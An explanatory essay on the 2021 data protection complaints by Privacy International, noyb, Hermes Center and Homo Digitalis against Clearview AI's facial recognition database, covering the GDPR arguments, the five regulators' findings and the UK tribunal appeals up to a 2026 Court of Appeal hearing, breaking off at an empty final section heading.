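# The 2021 complaints against Clearview AI by Privacy International, noyb, Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis

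## Who filed the complaints, where, and how Clearview's face search works

On 27 May 2021, four European digital rights groups filed complaints against Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them. Privacy International filed with the regulators of the United Kingdom and France, Hermes Center with Italy's, Homo Digitalis with Greece's and noyb with Austria's. The groups argued that Clearview was breaking European data protection law on a mass scale by putting the faces of people in Europe into a searchable database without asking them. All five regulators later found Clearview's practices unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal, a British appeal court, ruled that the United Kingdom's version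 of that law applies to the company.

Privacy International is a London charity that campaigns against surveillance by governments and companies. The Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights does similar work in Italy, and Homo Digitalis is a Greek non-profit whose members include many lawyers. noyb, short for "none of your business", is Max Schrems's organisation in Vienna. Schrems is an Austrian lawyer known for his court cases against Facebook.

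Clearview dates from 2017, according to CNIL (2022), the French regulator. It worked in deliberate secrecy until January 2020, when a New York Times investigation described its work. Meyer (2021), in *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI’s facial recognition service*, wrote that the newspaper had also found private individuals using the app to spy on others, and that American civil liberties advocates had sued Clearview in California and Illinois. By the time of the European filings, Clearview was advertising "the largest known database of 3+ billion facial images" and thousands of police agencies as customers. By October 2025, noyb reported, Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion photos.

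### From a photograph to a match

In its submission to the British regulator, Privacy International divided Clearview's process into five steps, starting with scraping. An automated program goes through public web pages and copies any image in which it detects a human face. Clearview told DW that its sources include news sites, mugshot websites and public social media. The program also collects metadata, which is information that accompanies the image, such as the website's title and link (Homo Digitalis, 2021). The link matters because the page it leads to will often name the person in the picture.

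Clearview then stores the images and metadata indefinitely. It keeps its copy of a photograph even after someone deletes the original from a social media account.

In the third step, software converts each face into a facial vector, a list of 512 numbers that represents its features. Two photographs of the same person's face should give more similar vectors than photographs of different people. Searching through the vectors of three billion faces one by one would be slow, so Clearview also hashes them, computing a shorter value from each vector to use as an index.

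In the last step, a customer uploads a photograph, such as a still from a security camera. The software computes a vector and a hash for the new face in the same way, looks for similar stored faces, and returns the matching pictures. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022) records what Clearview told the Italian regulator about this step. The customer gets images, any metadata, and the web address of each source. Clearview said that it does not link vectors to names, and that its contracts require customers to confirm any identification independently. It also said that it does not pass on the location data embedded in some photographs, though customers, like anyone else, can see that data by following the link to the original.

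A match is therefore a judgement that two faces are similar, and it can be wrong. Clearview scrapes, stores, measures and indexes every face its program finds, whether or not a customer ever searches for that person. The groups objected to all of these steps, so they would have had a case even if no European police force had ever used the app.

### The law behind the complaints

The groups relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of information about people since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both laws protect personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable person, including photographs. Their duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the data.

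A controller needs a legal ground to process personal data, and Article 6 lists the possible grounds. They include consent and legitimate interests, the second of which permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate purpose unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Article 9 forbids processing special category data, such as data about health or religion, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Biometric data, which come from the technical processing of bodily features and can uniquely identify a person, belong to this category when a controller uses them for identification. An ordinary photograph does not automatically count as biometric data, but the groups argued that Clearview's vectors do and that neither article permits the company's processing.

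Articles 2 and 3 determine whether the GDPR applies. Article 2 sets its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers, and excludes some state activities. Article 3 sets its territorial scope, which includes companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or if their processing relates to monitoring those people's behaviour there. Clearview denies doing either.

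Each country has a public authority that enforces these rules: the ICO in the United Kingdom, the CNIL in France, the Garante in Italy, the Hellenic DPA in Greece and the DSB in Austria. They can investigate, order a company to stop processing data or to erase it, and impose fines. The individual right that mattered most in 2021 was Article 15, which lets anyone make an "access request" to see the data that a controller holds about them.

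### What the access requests turned up

Two members of Privacy International's staff sent Clearview access requests. One got back three photographs of themselves. The other got eight, along with her name, which is a little surprising because Clearview says it keeps no information on names. Perhaps the name came in with the scraped metadata, for instance in the title of a web page. Clearview also sent her some data about a stranger, which shows a separate weakness in how it answered requests.

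Four individuals complained to the Italian regulator about Clearview during 2021. Three attached similar search reports from the company, which listed three, 13 and nine images. The fourth had heard nothing after two reminders. Including the Privacy International staff, five people received reports, which listed 36 images in total.

In Greece, Marina Zacharopoulou, a lawyer and member of Homo Digitalis, asked Clearview for her data in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. Clearview acknowledged her request but did not give her the data. In France, several people had told the CNIL between May and December 2020 that they were having difficulty getting Clearview to show them their data or erase it.

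Clearview asked people making requests for a copy of an identity document, and some of the Italian complainants objected. The company explained that it could find a person only by searching with a face, not a name, and that an official document guarded against fraudulent requests. The explanation is coherent, but the requirement meant that people had to send Clearview a picture of their face to learn whether it already had one.

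These replies came from Clearview's own system, so they are good evidence that it held photographs of particular people in Europe and of where it had found them. Clearview did not dispute this. Meyer quoted its response to the complaints, which was that the results "only contain publicly available information, just like thousands of others we have processed". The replies don't show how many Europeans are in the database, because there are only a handful of them and the people who ask are not a random sample. They also don't show whether a customer ever searched for the person. An empty reply would prove little, since it would mean only that the software had found no match.

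The groups had to rely on press reports to identify Clearview's customers. Privacy International cited reports that Clearview had contracts with law enforcement authorities in Europe. When Homo Digitalis asked the Greek police, they denied working with the company. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it had "never had any contracts with any EU customer". Less than a month later, the company told the Italian regulator in its written defence that European government agencies had held a small number of trial accounts, all of which it had closed by March 2020. Both statements can be true if the trials involved no contract. The press was therefore right that European authorities had used the service, but the reports of contracts remained unproven.

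### Five filings of different kinds

The groups spoke of five complaints, but the filings did not all have the same legal status. Article 77 of the GDPR gives the right to complain to the person whose data are at stake, and Article 80 allows that person to have an organisation act for them. A regulator must look into such a complaint, and the complainant can go to court if the regulator fails to report on progress within three months. Someone who only sends in information has neither of these rights. Privacy International announced that the regulators had three months to respond, but even for a complaint under Article 77, that is the deadline for a progress report, not a decision.

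In Britain, Privacy International's filing was a submission to assist an investigation already open. The ICO had begun a joint inquiry with its Australian counterpart in July 2020, according to SCL's *ICO and Australian Information Commissioner conclude joint investigation into Clearview AI* (2021), and was examining the scraped data and the use of biometrics. The French filing was a formal complaint (*réclamation*), which added to the individual complaints the CNIL had been receiving for a year.

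The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) reports that Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of a person dissatisfied with Clearview's handling of an access request, and also asked the authority to examine the company's practices as a whole. The Austrian case also began with one man's access request and complaint, as EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) confirms. The Austrian order protected only him. In noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023), noyb's lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position. The complaint's focus on one person does not fully explain the order's narrow scope, since the Austrian authority said it might still issue a general ban.

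The published Italian decision blacks out the names, so Hermes Center's filing has to be identified by inference. The decision lists four individual complaints as *reclami* and letters from organisations separately as *segnalazioni*, or reports. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), an official summary in English, calls the letters "alerts". One organisation sent its report on 25 May 2021, two days before the joint announcement, and raised the legal basis, the general principles of data protection and the risks of police use. The other organisation had first written in February. The May report is almost certainly Hermes Center's, which would make the Italian filing legally a report rather than a complaint.

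Hermes Center filed its complaint after the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had already begun proceedings against Clearview. The Garante had started its inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports, put questions to Clearview on 9 March 2021, and notified the company of formal proceedings on 22 April. Hermes Center later wrote, in EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data*, that its complaint had motivated the Italian fine. The dates do not support that as an account of how the case began, though the complaint may have added arguments to it.

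### Why the groups filed in five countries

One complaint against a company with an office in the EU can have effect across several member states. Article 56 of the GDPR makes the regulator in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment the lead authority for cross-border processing, and the other regulators work through it. This is why so many cases against large American technology firms end up in Ireland. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so, as Meyer concluded, no authority would naturally take the lead. Each authority instead acts for its own territory under Article 55, and the official summaries of the Italian and Austrian decisions both classify them as national cases. The groups said Clearview was obliged to appoint a representative in the EU, but doing so would not have given it a lead regulator, because a representative does not count as an establishment.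 The ICO was outside this system anyway because the United Kingdom had left the EU.

Earlier cases had shown that a single authority could settle little. Hamburg's data protection authority had told Clearview to delete one person's data. Sweden's regulator had found in early 2021 that the Swedish police had used the app illegally, but the finding was against the police, and Clearview later described the account as one of its closed trials. Canada's privacy commissioners had gone further, telling the company in February 2021 to stay out of the country, and Clearview later said it had stopped all processing there. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators coordinate their work, had said in 2020 that police use of such a service would "likely not be consistent" with EU law, but this opinion concerned Clearview's possible customers and did not require the company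 to do anything.

The groups asked the five regulators to act together. They wanted findings that Clearview had no legal basis for its database, that it had violated the rules on transparency and on using data only for stated purposes, and that European police could not lawfully use the tool under the separate EU directive on law enforcement data. The groups could not compel a joint decision, and the closest they could come was to file nearly identical arguments with several regulators at once. Privacy International expected a common ruling against Clearview to have "meaningful ramifications for the company's operations globally".

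## Whether collecting public photographs for face search is lawful

The groups argued that Clearview needed a legal ground for copying photographs and a further, stricter justification for turning the faces in them into vectors, and that it had neither. Clearview's main answer was that the photographs were already public. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to show that it complies with the law, so the groups did not have to rule out every possible justification.

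Clearview mainly argued that European law did not apply to it. In Britain, the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* of May 2022 records that the company offered no fallback argument in case the law did apply. The ICO took this as acceptance that any claim to have complied would be "hopeless". That is a strong inference to draw from silence, since a company that denies a regulator's authority may have tactical reasons for not arguing the rest. In France, Clearview filed no defence to the charges, according to CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning Clearview AI* (2022). It gave fuller answers in Italy, and most of what follows about its position comes from Garante Privacy's record of them.

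Clearview also told the Garante that it only supplied a tool, and that its customers were the controllers because they chose whom to search for and what to do with the results. The Garante disagreed because Clearview decides which sites to scrape, designs the algorithm and keeps the database, all before a customer uploads anything. The ICO held Clearview solely responsible for building the database, and responsible along with the customer for each search. So even if customers alone were responsible for the searches, as Clearview argued, Clearview would have had to justify the database.

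### When a photograph becomes sensitive data

The complaint's example is a picture on a church website. If the picture shows a woman in the congregation, Clearview's program processes her personal data when it copies the picture. That processing requires a legal ground under Article 6 but not necessarily an exception under Article 9.

Article 9 of the GDPR can apply to a woman's photograph for two separate reasons once Clearview has processed it. The software computes a vector from her face, and that vector is biometric data. Clearview also stores the title and link of the page where it found the photograph, which may connect her face to a religion.

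The stronger argument under Article 9 is that the face vector is biometric data, whatever website the picture came from. The link to the website is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether a person pictured on a church website is a member of the church or, say, a wedding guest or an electrician. The Garante made much the same point about metadata as the groups, citing the websites of religious associations, unions and political parties, but its finding of a breach of Article 9 referred only to the biometric data.

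Clearview argued that nobody could learn anything intelligible about a person's features from a vector, and that it did not link vectors to names. It made this argument to show that it did not monitor behaviour, but the argument would also apply here. It may be true of a vector on its own, but Clearview uses the vector to pick out one person's pictures from billions of others, then gives the customer links to the pages they came from. The ICO classed both the stored vectors and those computed from customers' uploads as special category data, and noted that Clearview had not suggested otherwise. The CNIL likewise treated the biometric template as separate data from the photograph.

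Clearview therefore needed both an Article 6 ground and an Article 9 exception. The Garante stressed that meeting one requirement does not make up for failing to meet the other.

### Legitimate interests

Clearview had not asked for anyone's consent. The CNIL also ruled out the grounds of contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task, which left only legitimate interests. Clearview did not expressly claim this ground in Italy, but the Garante took the company's comparison of itself with Google as an implicit claim. Relying on legitimate interests involves three tests: purpose, necessity and balance.

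The Garante treated Clearview's pursuit of profit as a legitimate interest, and the CNIL was willing to assume that it was one. Clearview emphasised public safety instead, telling the Garante that its service shortened investigations and helped police identify violent criminals, paedophiles and drug traffickers. The CNIL held that Clearview processed the data solely for commercial purposes, whatever police forces did with the search engine. That seems a little hasty, because Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties, and Clearview could have argued that its customers had an interest in solving crimes. Neither Clearview nor the CNIL raised this argument in the CNIL's proceedings.

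The regulators paid very little attention to necessity. The CNIL stated the requirement and then turned to balancing the interests, while the Garante went straight to the balancing. Whether the copying is necessary depends a good deal on how one describes its purpose. Selling searches of every face on the public web does require copying all of them. If the purpose is to identify suspects and victims, it is harder to see why the company must keep everyone else's face too. Clearview could reply that nobody knows in advance whose face the police will need, but the same reasoning would justify a database of the whole population.

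Both regulators rejected legitimate interests as a legal ground because people's rights outweighed Clearview's interests. The CNIL pointed to the large number of photographs Clearview might hold of a single person, the other details of private life that came with them, and the biometric template, which it regarded as a significant intrusion in itself. It estimated that the database probably affected several million people in France. Clearview had blocked a few hundred web addresses of popular adult sites but had no filter for pictures of children. The Garante also counted the presence of children against the company, along with the risk of discrimination.

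The groups drew on *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name. The court decided that a search engine's economic interest could not by itself justify a serious interference with privacy. It also gave weight to internet users' interest in finding information. That interest is a weaker justification for Clearview than for Google, because the public cannot use Clearview's search.

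The other large factor was what people expect. The CNIL accepted that people who put photographs online may expect strangers to look at them occasionally, but not that they expect a company they have no dealings with, and have mostly never heard of, to use them in a facial recognition system. The Greek regulator reasoned similarly, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*.

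The CNIL did not rely only on what people expect to happen to their photographs. Expectations are a slightly awkward basis for a ruling, because publicity changes them. If everyone had heard of Clearview, people might well expect it to have their photographs, but it would be strange if that made the database lawful. The CNIL also relied on how intrusive the database was, and a biometric database of this size would still be intrusive if everyone knew about it.

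### Photographs "manifestly made public"

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban on processing sensitive data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". Privacy International argued that this exception, the closest to Clearview's defence, did not apply.

The exception applies only when people have made their own data public. If a wedding guest posts a photograph of herself with nine other people, it cannot cover those nine, because they did not post the picture and some of them may not know that it exists. Clearview's program copies any picture in which it finds a face, whoever posted it. When the ICO considered fairness, it likewise noted that third parties, rather than the people shown, had put vast numbers of the images online. The exception therefore can't justify the database as a whole, even if it covers some of the pictures.

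A selfie on an open social media account is a harder case, because the person in it chose to publish it. But the sensitive data are in the facial vector that Clearview computed from the photograph afterwards, and it is difficult to say that she manifestly made public something that did not yet exist. This argument seems right, although it means the exception would almost never apply to facial vectors, because hardly anyone publishes their own.

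The British, French and Italian regulators did not examine the selfie case. The ICO found that no Article 9 exception applied and that Clearview had not tried to argue for one. Datenschutz notizen's *The highest fine ever imposed by the Greek DPA on Clearview AI* reports that the Greek authority also found that none applied. The Garante's reasoning makes the exception less important, because even where people have manifestly made sensitive data public, a company still needs an Article 6 ground, and publication alone does not supply one.

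### The comparison with Google

Clearview's most developed argument was that it does what Google does. It told the Garante that both services give a snapshot of what is on the web at the time of the search, with links to the original pages. It submitted screenshots of Google image searches for the names of two of the Italian complainants, and claimed that its results revealed less about a person than a Google search for their name would. It reasoned that, since everyone presumes Google complies with European law, Clearview's processing would also have to be lawful if that law applied.

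The complaint replied that website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages, and that many sites' terms of service forbid scraping. It added that people who post photographs may reasonably expect a search engine to find them, but not expect a company to build a face search from them.

The point about robots.txt is the weakest, because website operators set the file and the person in the photograph may have had no say in it. The use of robots.txt may not clearly distinguish the two companies either, since the CNIL described Clearview's collection as covering images that a search engine can access.

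The terms of service are somewhat better evidence of what users expect. The Garante noted that social networks almost always prohibit scraping, and that Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had reportedly sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop. Someone who posts on a site that bans scraping has some reason to think that companies won't scrape it. But a breach of the terms is primarily a matter between the website and the scraper, and it doesn't settle whether the processing was lawful under the GDPR.

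The point about people's expectations is the strongest part of the reply, especially since the two services work differently. A Google search for a person usually starts with a name, while a Clearview search starts with a face, which a stranger can photograph in the street. People who are happy to appear in search results for their name have not thereby agreed to let strangers identify them from a photograph.

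The Garante called the comparison with ordinary search engines entirely unfounded. It added that an ordinary search engine does not compute biometric data from the pictures it finds, and that Clearview keeps its own copies without updating them. Keeping old copies also weakens Clearview's wider defence that the pictures are publicly available, because some of them are no longer public.

The comparison with search engines does weaken a broader version of the groups' case. If copying personal data from public pages without consent were always unlawful, ordinary search engines would be unlawful too. But *Google Spain* did not give search engines a general exemption. As the Garante pointed out, the court treated a search engine's processing as separate from that of the websites it indexes, and recognised that a list of results can amount to a more or less detailed profile of a person. Google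 therefore has to justify its own processing, and Clearview would have to do the same.

### Transparency, fairness and purpose limitation

The general principles in Article 5 also apply, whatever legal ground a company has. The ICO found the processing unfair and not transparent because it was invisible to the people concerned, who would learn of it only if they came across Clearview's website or a news report. Article 14 requires a company that gets someone's personal data from another source to tell that person about it. Clearview could have argued that it had no practical way of doing this, since it has no contact details for most of the people in its database, but it did not make that argument to the ICO.

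The Garante found that the older version of Clearview's privacy policy cited the GDPR but did not specify the legitimate interest Clearview was pursuing or how long it kept the pictures. The new version, which took effect on 20 March 2021, eleven days after the Garante's first letter, did not mention the GDPR.

It is harder to argue that Clearview breached purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Clearview arguably never changed its purpose, since it has only ever used the pictures for face search. The Garante reasoned that someone who posts a picture on a social network does so for a particular purpose, such as being visible to other users there, and that this purpose limits what others may do with it. This reading protects people better, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by making its own copy. However,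 the British, French and Greek regulators did not include purpose limitation among the breaches they found.

The ICO and the Garante both found that Clearview kept data for too long, or at least that it had set no limit. Several regulators also objected to how it handled individual requests. The CNIL found that one Frenchwoman needed seven letters and more than four months to get an answer, which left out most of the information that Article 15 requires. The Garante considered Clearview's demand for an identity document excessive because the company was already asking for a photograph to search with. The ICO held that even having to send a photograph discouraged people from using their rights.

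### Police use

The groups' last argument concerned police use of Clearview under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state implements through its own legislation. Privacy International argued that such use would have no basis in law and would be neither necessary nor proportionate. Clearview told the Garante that it was up to its customers, as with any other technology supplier, to check whether their use was legal.

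None of the five regulators listed a breach of the directive in its decision against Clearview. This is unsurprising, because the directive mainly binds law enforcement authorities and the company was the only party accused. In September 2021 one of the organisations that had written to the Garante asked it to establish whether the Italian state police had used the service. The Garante recorded the request but made no finding on it in the Clearview decision. The ICO had firmer evidence of police use. At least five British law enforcement bodies had tried the service, running about 721 searches, some of them duplicates. The ICO treated the trials as evidence that the database contained many people in the UK, and did not rule on whether the police had acted lawfully.

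The closest thing to a ruling in these documents is an opinion on Europol, the EU's police agency, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Garante cited this opinion, in which the supervisor concluded that Clearview set its own purposes and so could not count as a contractor processing data on Europol's behalf. The Garante took this to mean that Europol could not use the service under the rule the supervisor had considered. The opinion did not bind national police forces, and the Italian moratorium on facial recognition in public places, which the Garante also mentioned, made an exception for police.

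### Where the five decisions agree and differ

All five regulators found that Clearview had no legal ground under Article 6, but the other breaches they found varied. The Greek column below is based on the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, and the Austrian column is based on the EDPB's summary of the Austrian decision.

| Breach found | UK | France | Italy | Greece | Austria |
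|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal ground (Article 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive data (Article 9) | Yes | No finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General principles (Article 5) | Yes | No finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informing people (Articles 13 and 14) | Yes | No finding | Yes | Yes | No finding |
| Access to data (Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No finding |

The French column has no entry under Article 9, probably more because of procedure than disagreement. The CNIL's formal order to Clearview in November 2021 covered only Articles 6, 12, 15 and 17, and its later decision dealt with those articles and the company's failure to cooperate. When setting the fine, the CNIL described the biometric templates as sensitive data under Article 9.

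The regulators also reached their shared finding on Article 6 in different ways. The CNIL and the Garante weighed Clearview's interests against people's rights and explained why the rights outweighed the interests, the CNIL in more detail. The ICO did not weigh them and relied instead on the burden of proof. Clearview had to show that it had a legal ground, and it had not tried to.

The British and Italian regulators reached different conclusions, on different grounds, about Article 22, which protects people from significant decisions made solely by automated means. Italy's Garante dropped its charge because it had no evidence that Clearview made such decisions, and thought that at most its customers might. Britain's ICO found a breach because Clearview obstructed people who wanted to exercise their rights, including those under Article 22, but it did not find that the software had made decisions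 about anyone.

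## Whether European law reaches a company based in the United States

Clearview mainly argued that European regulators had no authority over it. It is a Delaware company with servers in Virginia and no office in the EU or the United Kingdom. The groups therefore relied on both grounds in Article 3(2) of the GDPR, which covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The UK GDPR has the same rule for people in the United Kingdom.

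### Offering services

To show that Clearview had offered services in Europe, the complaint cited press reports that British police had tried the app, a map of the company's international expansion, and its old privacy policy, which referred to the GDPR. The map shows at most where Clearview hoped to sell, and a company may cite a law in its privacy policy out of caution. The press reports were better evidence and turned out to be right. But the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023) records that the British trials ran only from June 2019 to March 2020, ending more than a year before the groups filed their complaints. The trials could therefore hardly show that Clearview was still offering services in Britain.

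Another difficulty is that Article 3(2) refers to offering services to "such data subjects", which seems to mean the people whose data the company processes. Clearview processes the faces of the public but offers its service to the police. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about an American news publication, the Court of Appeal took a looser view. It considered it arguable that processing data about the subject of an article could relate to offering journalism to readers in the EU. By the same reasoning, processing a stranger's face could relate to offering searches to a British detective, but the court did not decide the point.

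The ICO avoided this difficulty by relying only on monitoring when it took action against Clearview.

### Monitoring behaviour

The GDPR does not define monitoring. Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, it depends on whether people are "tracked on the internet", including the potential later use of techniques to profile them. The European Data Protection Board's guidance counts online collection of personal data as monitoring only if the controller has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about people's behaviour. The board's examples of monitoring include CCTV and advertising based on what people do online.

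The groups considered the service itself the best evidence of monitoring, because it can gather pictures of one person from many websites. Clearview replied that its software compares faces and cannot recognise or analyse behaviour. It added that any information about behaviour in the search results was incidental and already public.

### The exclusion for activities outside EU law

Clearview also relied on Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR, which excludes processing that forms part of an activity outside EU law. Recital 16 gives national security as an example. Clearview said that it served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors, and that their work was outside EU law. If so, the GDPR would not apply even to processing related to monitoring people in Europe.

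Unlike the EU GDPR, the UK GDPR puts this exclusion in its definition of which processing by foreign companies it covers. Both laws mattered in the British case because the EU GDPR applied in the UK until the end of 2020, but the tribunals treated the question as the same under each.

### The First-tier Tribunal's decision

Clearview appealed against the ICO's fine and order in June 2022. The First-tier Tribunal dealt first with whether the ICO had jurisdiction and did not consider whether Clearview had broken any rules. It gave its decision on 17 October 2023, almost eleven months after the hearing.

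The First-tier Tribunal began by asking what behaviour is. It suggested that a description of behaviour will include a verb and go beyond facts such as a person's height, hair colour or name. The panel did not treat this as a definitive test, and a verb alone is not enough to identify behaviour, since "has brown hair" also contains one. Its examples are more helpful, and include where people are, what they are carrying or wearing, and whom they associate with.

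The panel had seen sample search results from which an investigator could infer whether someone smoked, had a partner, could drive or had been arrested. In one case the service had helped locate a wanted person who had posted their travel arrangements online. The panel thought that merely identifying someone would not amount to monitoring, but it found that Clearview's clients also wanted to predict what people would do and make decisions about them, and that even a single search could amount to monitoring.

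The panel did not think that Clearview itself monitored anyone, because grouping similar facial vectors was a mathematical exercise that used no information about what people did. But it found that Clearview's processing was still "related to" monitoring, because Clearview's clients could not have monitored people without the database. The panel added that if Article 3 covered only a company's own monitoring, companies could easily avoid the law by leaving the monitoring to someone else.

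The monitored behaviour also had to take place in the United Kingdom, and the evidence for this was weaker. The panel inferred that a database of more than 20 billion images must include some pictures taken there. It accepted that a foreign police force investigating local crime was less likely to get a match for someone in Britain. But because criminal investigations cross borders, it concluded that some monitoring of behaviour in the United Kingdom was more likely than not. That inference seems reasonable at this scale, although the panel did not cite an example.

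Clearview nevertheless won because of the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a). The ICO had accepted that it could not regulate foreign governments. Clearview's general counsel, the only witness, gave unchallenged evidence that all the company's clients did law enforcement or national security work. The panel concluded that Clearview's own processing was therefore also outside EU law. It gave almost no reasons for extending the exclusion from the clients' activities to Clearview's, although this step most needed an argument.

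Clearview's general counsel told Biometric Update (2023) that the decision had "vindicated the common-sense position" that the company was not subject to the ICO's jurisdiction. Clearview did win on jurisdiction, but the panel had rejected its main argument, which was about territorial scope.

### The Upper Tribunal's reading of the exclusion

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, and Privacy International got permission to intervene, which allowed it to make arguments without being a party. It filed the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions against Clearview, but the judges would not accept new factual evidence and so did not rely on them. Privacy International had more success with its legal argument about Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR.

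In the Upper Tribunal case *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), all sides agreed that the ICO could not regulate foreign states, but they disagreed about why. The ICO read the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) as covering everything beyond the EU's powers, including the activities of foreign states. Privacy International said the exclusion covered only matters that the EU's member states had kept for themselves, such as national security. On its reading, foreign states are exempt under international law, not under Article 2(2)(a).

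Clearview argued that both readings made the exclusion pointless, because the EU could not have regulated those activities anyway. It said the exclusion must have been meant to prevent "back door regulation" of foreign states through private companies whose processing was closely connected to state functions.

On 6 October 2025, the Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that the exclusion must be interpreted strictly. The tribunal also used an analogy that Clearview's barrister had suggested, comparing EU law to the rules of a members' club. The judges thought it would be strange for such rules to include a provision about non-members. They accepted that, on this reading, the exclusion did little more than reassure member states, but noted that EU legislation often contains such provisions.

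Clearview had argued that its processing and a police force's became "two sides of the same coin" when an officer uploaded a photograph. The judges saw the officer's upload and Clearview's subsequent search as separate tasks. They also asked why the upload should matter so much when Clearview had already collected and stored the pictures in its database. Clearview's barrister accepted that this earlier stage did not overlap with the clients' work. This concession seems to me the most damaging point against the argument, because the groups objected mainly to the database, not to any particular search.

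Clearview had a stronger point when it said that regulating it would affect what foreign police could do. If it had to remove British faces, its American customers would have a less useful tool. But many rules for suppliers affect what their customers can buy, and a company does not become exempt from them by selling to a government. State immunity can protect a private company that acts as a state's servant or agent. Clearview did not claim to be one, and the claim would have been awkward alongside its argument that its processing was unrelated to any monitoring by its clients.

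The judges also doubted that all of Clearview's clients were themselves exempt. Some were private contractors, and the law firm commentary *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (Ashfords, 2026) explains that the First-tier Tribunal's findings were not specific enough to show that those contractors were exercising a state's authority.

### Monitoring without a human watcher

The Upper Tribunal also disagreed with the finding that Clearview did not monitor anyone. It held that monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later use it to profile people. A different company or a public body can do the profiling, and no human has to be watching.

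According to Ashfords, the judges compared Clearview's system to CCTV, which in their view monitors people as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody looks at the footage. They called Clearview's data "behaviourally rich", because the pictures might show someone smoking, drinking, holding money or attending a sporting event.

The CCTV analogy is a good answer to the argument that sorting vectors is only mathematics, because a camera does not understand behaviour either. The analogy is less helpful for deciding where monitoring ends, because an ordinary search engine also collects pictures of people automatically, and some users will search for people to make decisions about them. The best way to distinguish Clearview is by its purpose, which the European Data Protection Board's guidance treats as important. Clearview organises its whole collection so that a customer can find pictures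 of one person taken at different times and places. The operator of a search engine that added the same function would find it hard to argue that it was not monitoring people too.

The Upper Tribunal agreed with the lower tribunal that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring by someone else. The ICO therefore had two separate bases for jurisdiction, because Clearview monitored people itself and also supplied customers who did.

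The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must accept that the ICO had jurisdiction and decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview would bear the burden of proof there, because the Court of Appeal ruled in another case in 2024 that whoever appeals against an ICO penalty bears it. The Upper Tribunal interpreted the EU's GDPR as well as Britain's, but its ruling does not bind regulators or courts in the EU. The French, Italian, Greek and Austrian regulators had already applied the GDPR to Clearview.

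### The Court of Appeal hearing

Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and Privacy International intervened again. In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, Crane (2026) expected the case to be of wide interest to data protection lawyers.

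According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, Clearview's three grounds of appeal dispute that it monitors behaviour itself, that its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and that the UK GDPR applies when those clients are foreign states. Rijo relied on the written argument of Privacy International, an opponent of Clearview, because Clearview's own was not available.

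Clearview must win on the first of its three grounds, that it does not monitor people itself, and on one of the other two. It must show either that its processing is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that serving foreign states takes it outside the law. If Clearview monitors people itself, its clients' status makes no difference, because it does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

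This makes it especially important whether Clearview itself did any monitoring. The two tribunals disagreed about that, although both found that Clearview's processing was related to its clients' monitoring. If the Court of Appeal agrees with the First-tier Tribunal on both points, the case will depend on the argument about foreign states, on which the tribunals also disagreed.

Clearview argued at the hearing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). There is some evidence for the second claim, because the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview could not realistically work out where everyone in its database lived, which would make it hard to delete only British residents' data. But the Upper Tribunal held that proportionality was relevant to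 whether the ICO's notices were justified, not to whether it had the power to issue them. The severity of an order may therefore be a good reason to change it, but not to say that the law does not apply.

Privacy International replied that only foreign states themselves can claim that kind of protection, and that a private company does not acquire it by working for them. Its programme director, Tom West, warned in the organisation's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that security agencies could otherwise "outsource intrusive processing activities" to companies beyond the law's reach. This is a good reason to prefer Privacy International's interpretation, but the court has yet to rule on whether the wording supports it.

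### Three customers of the same database

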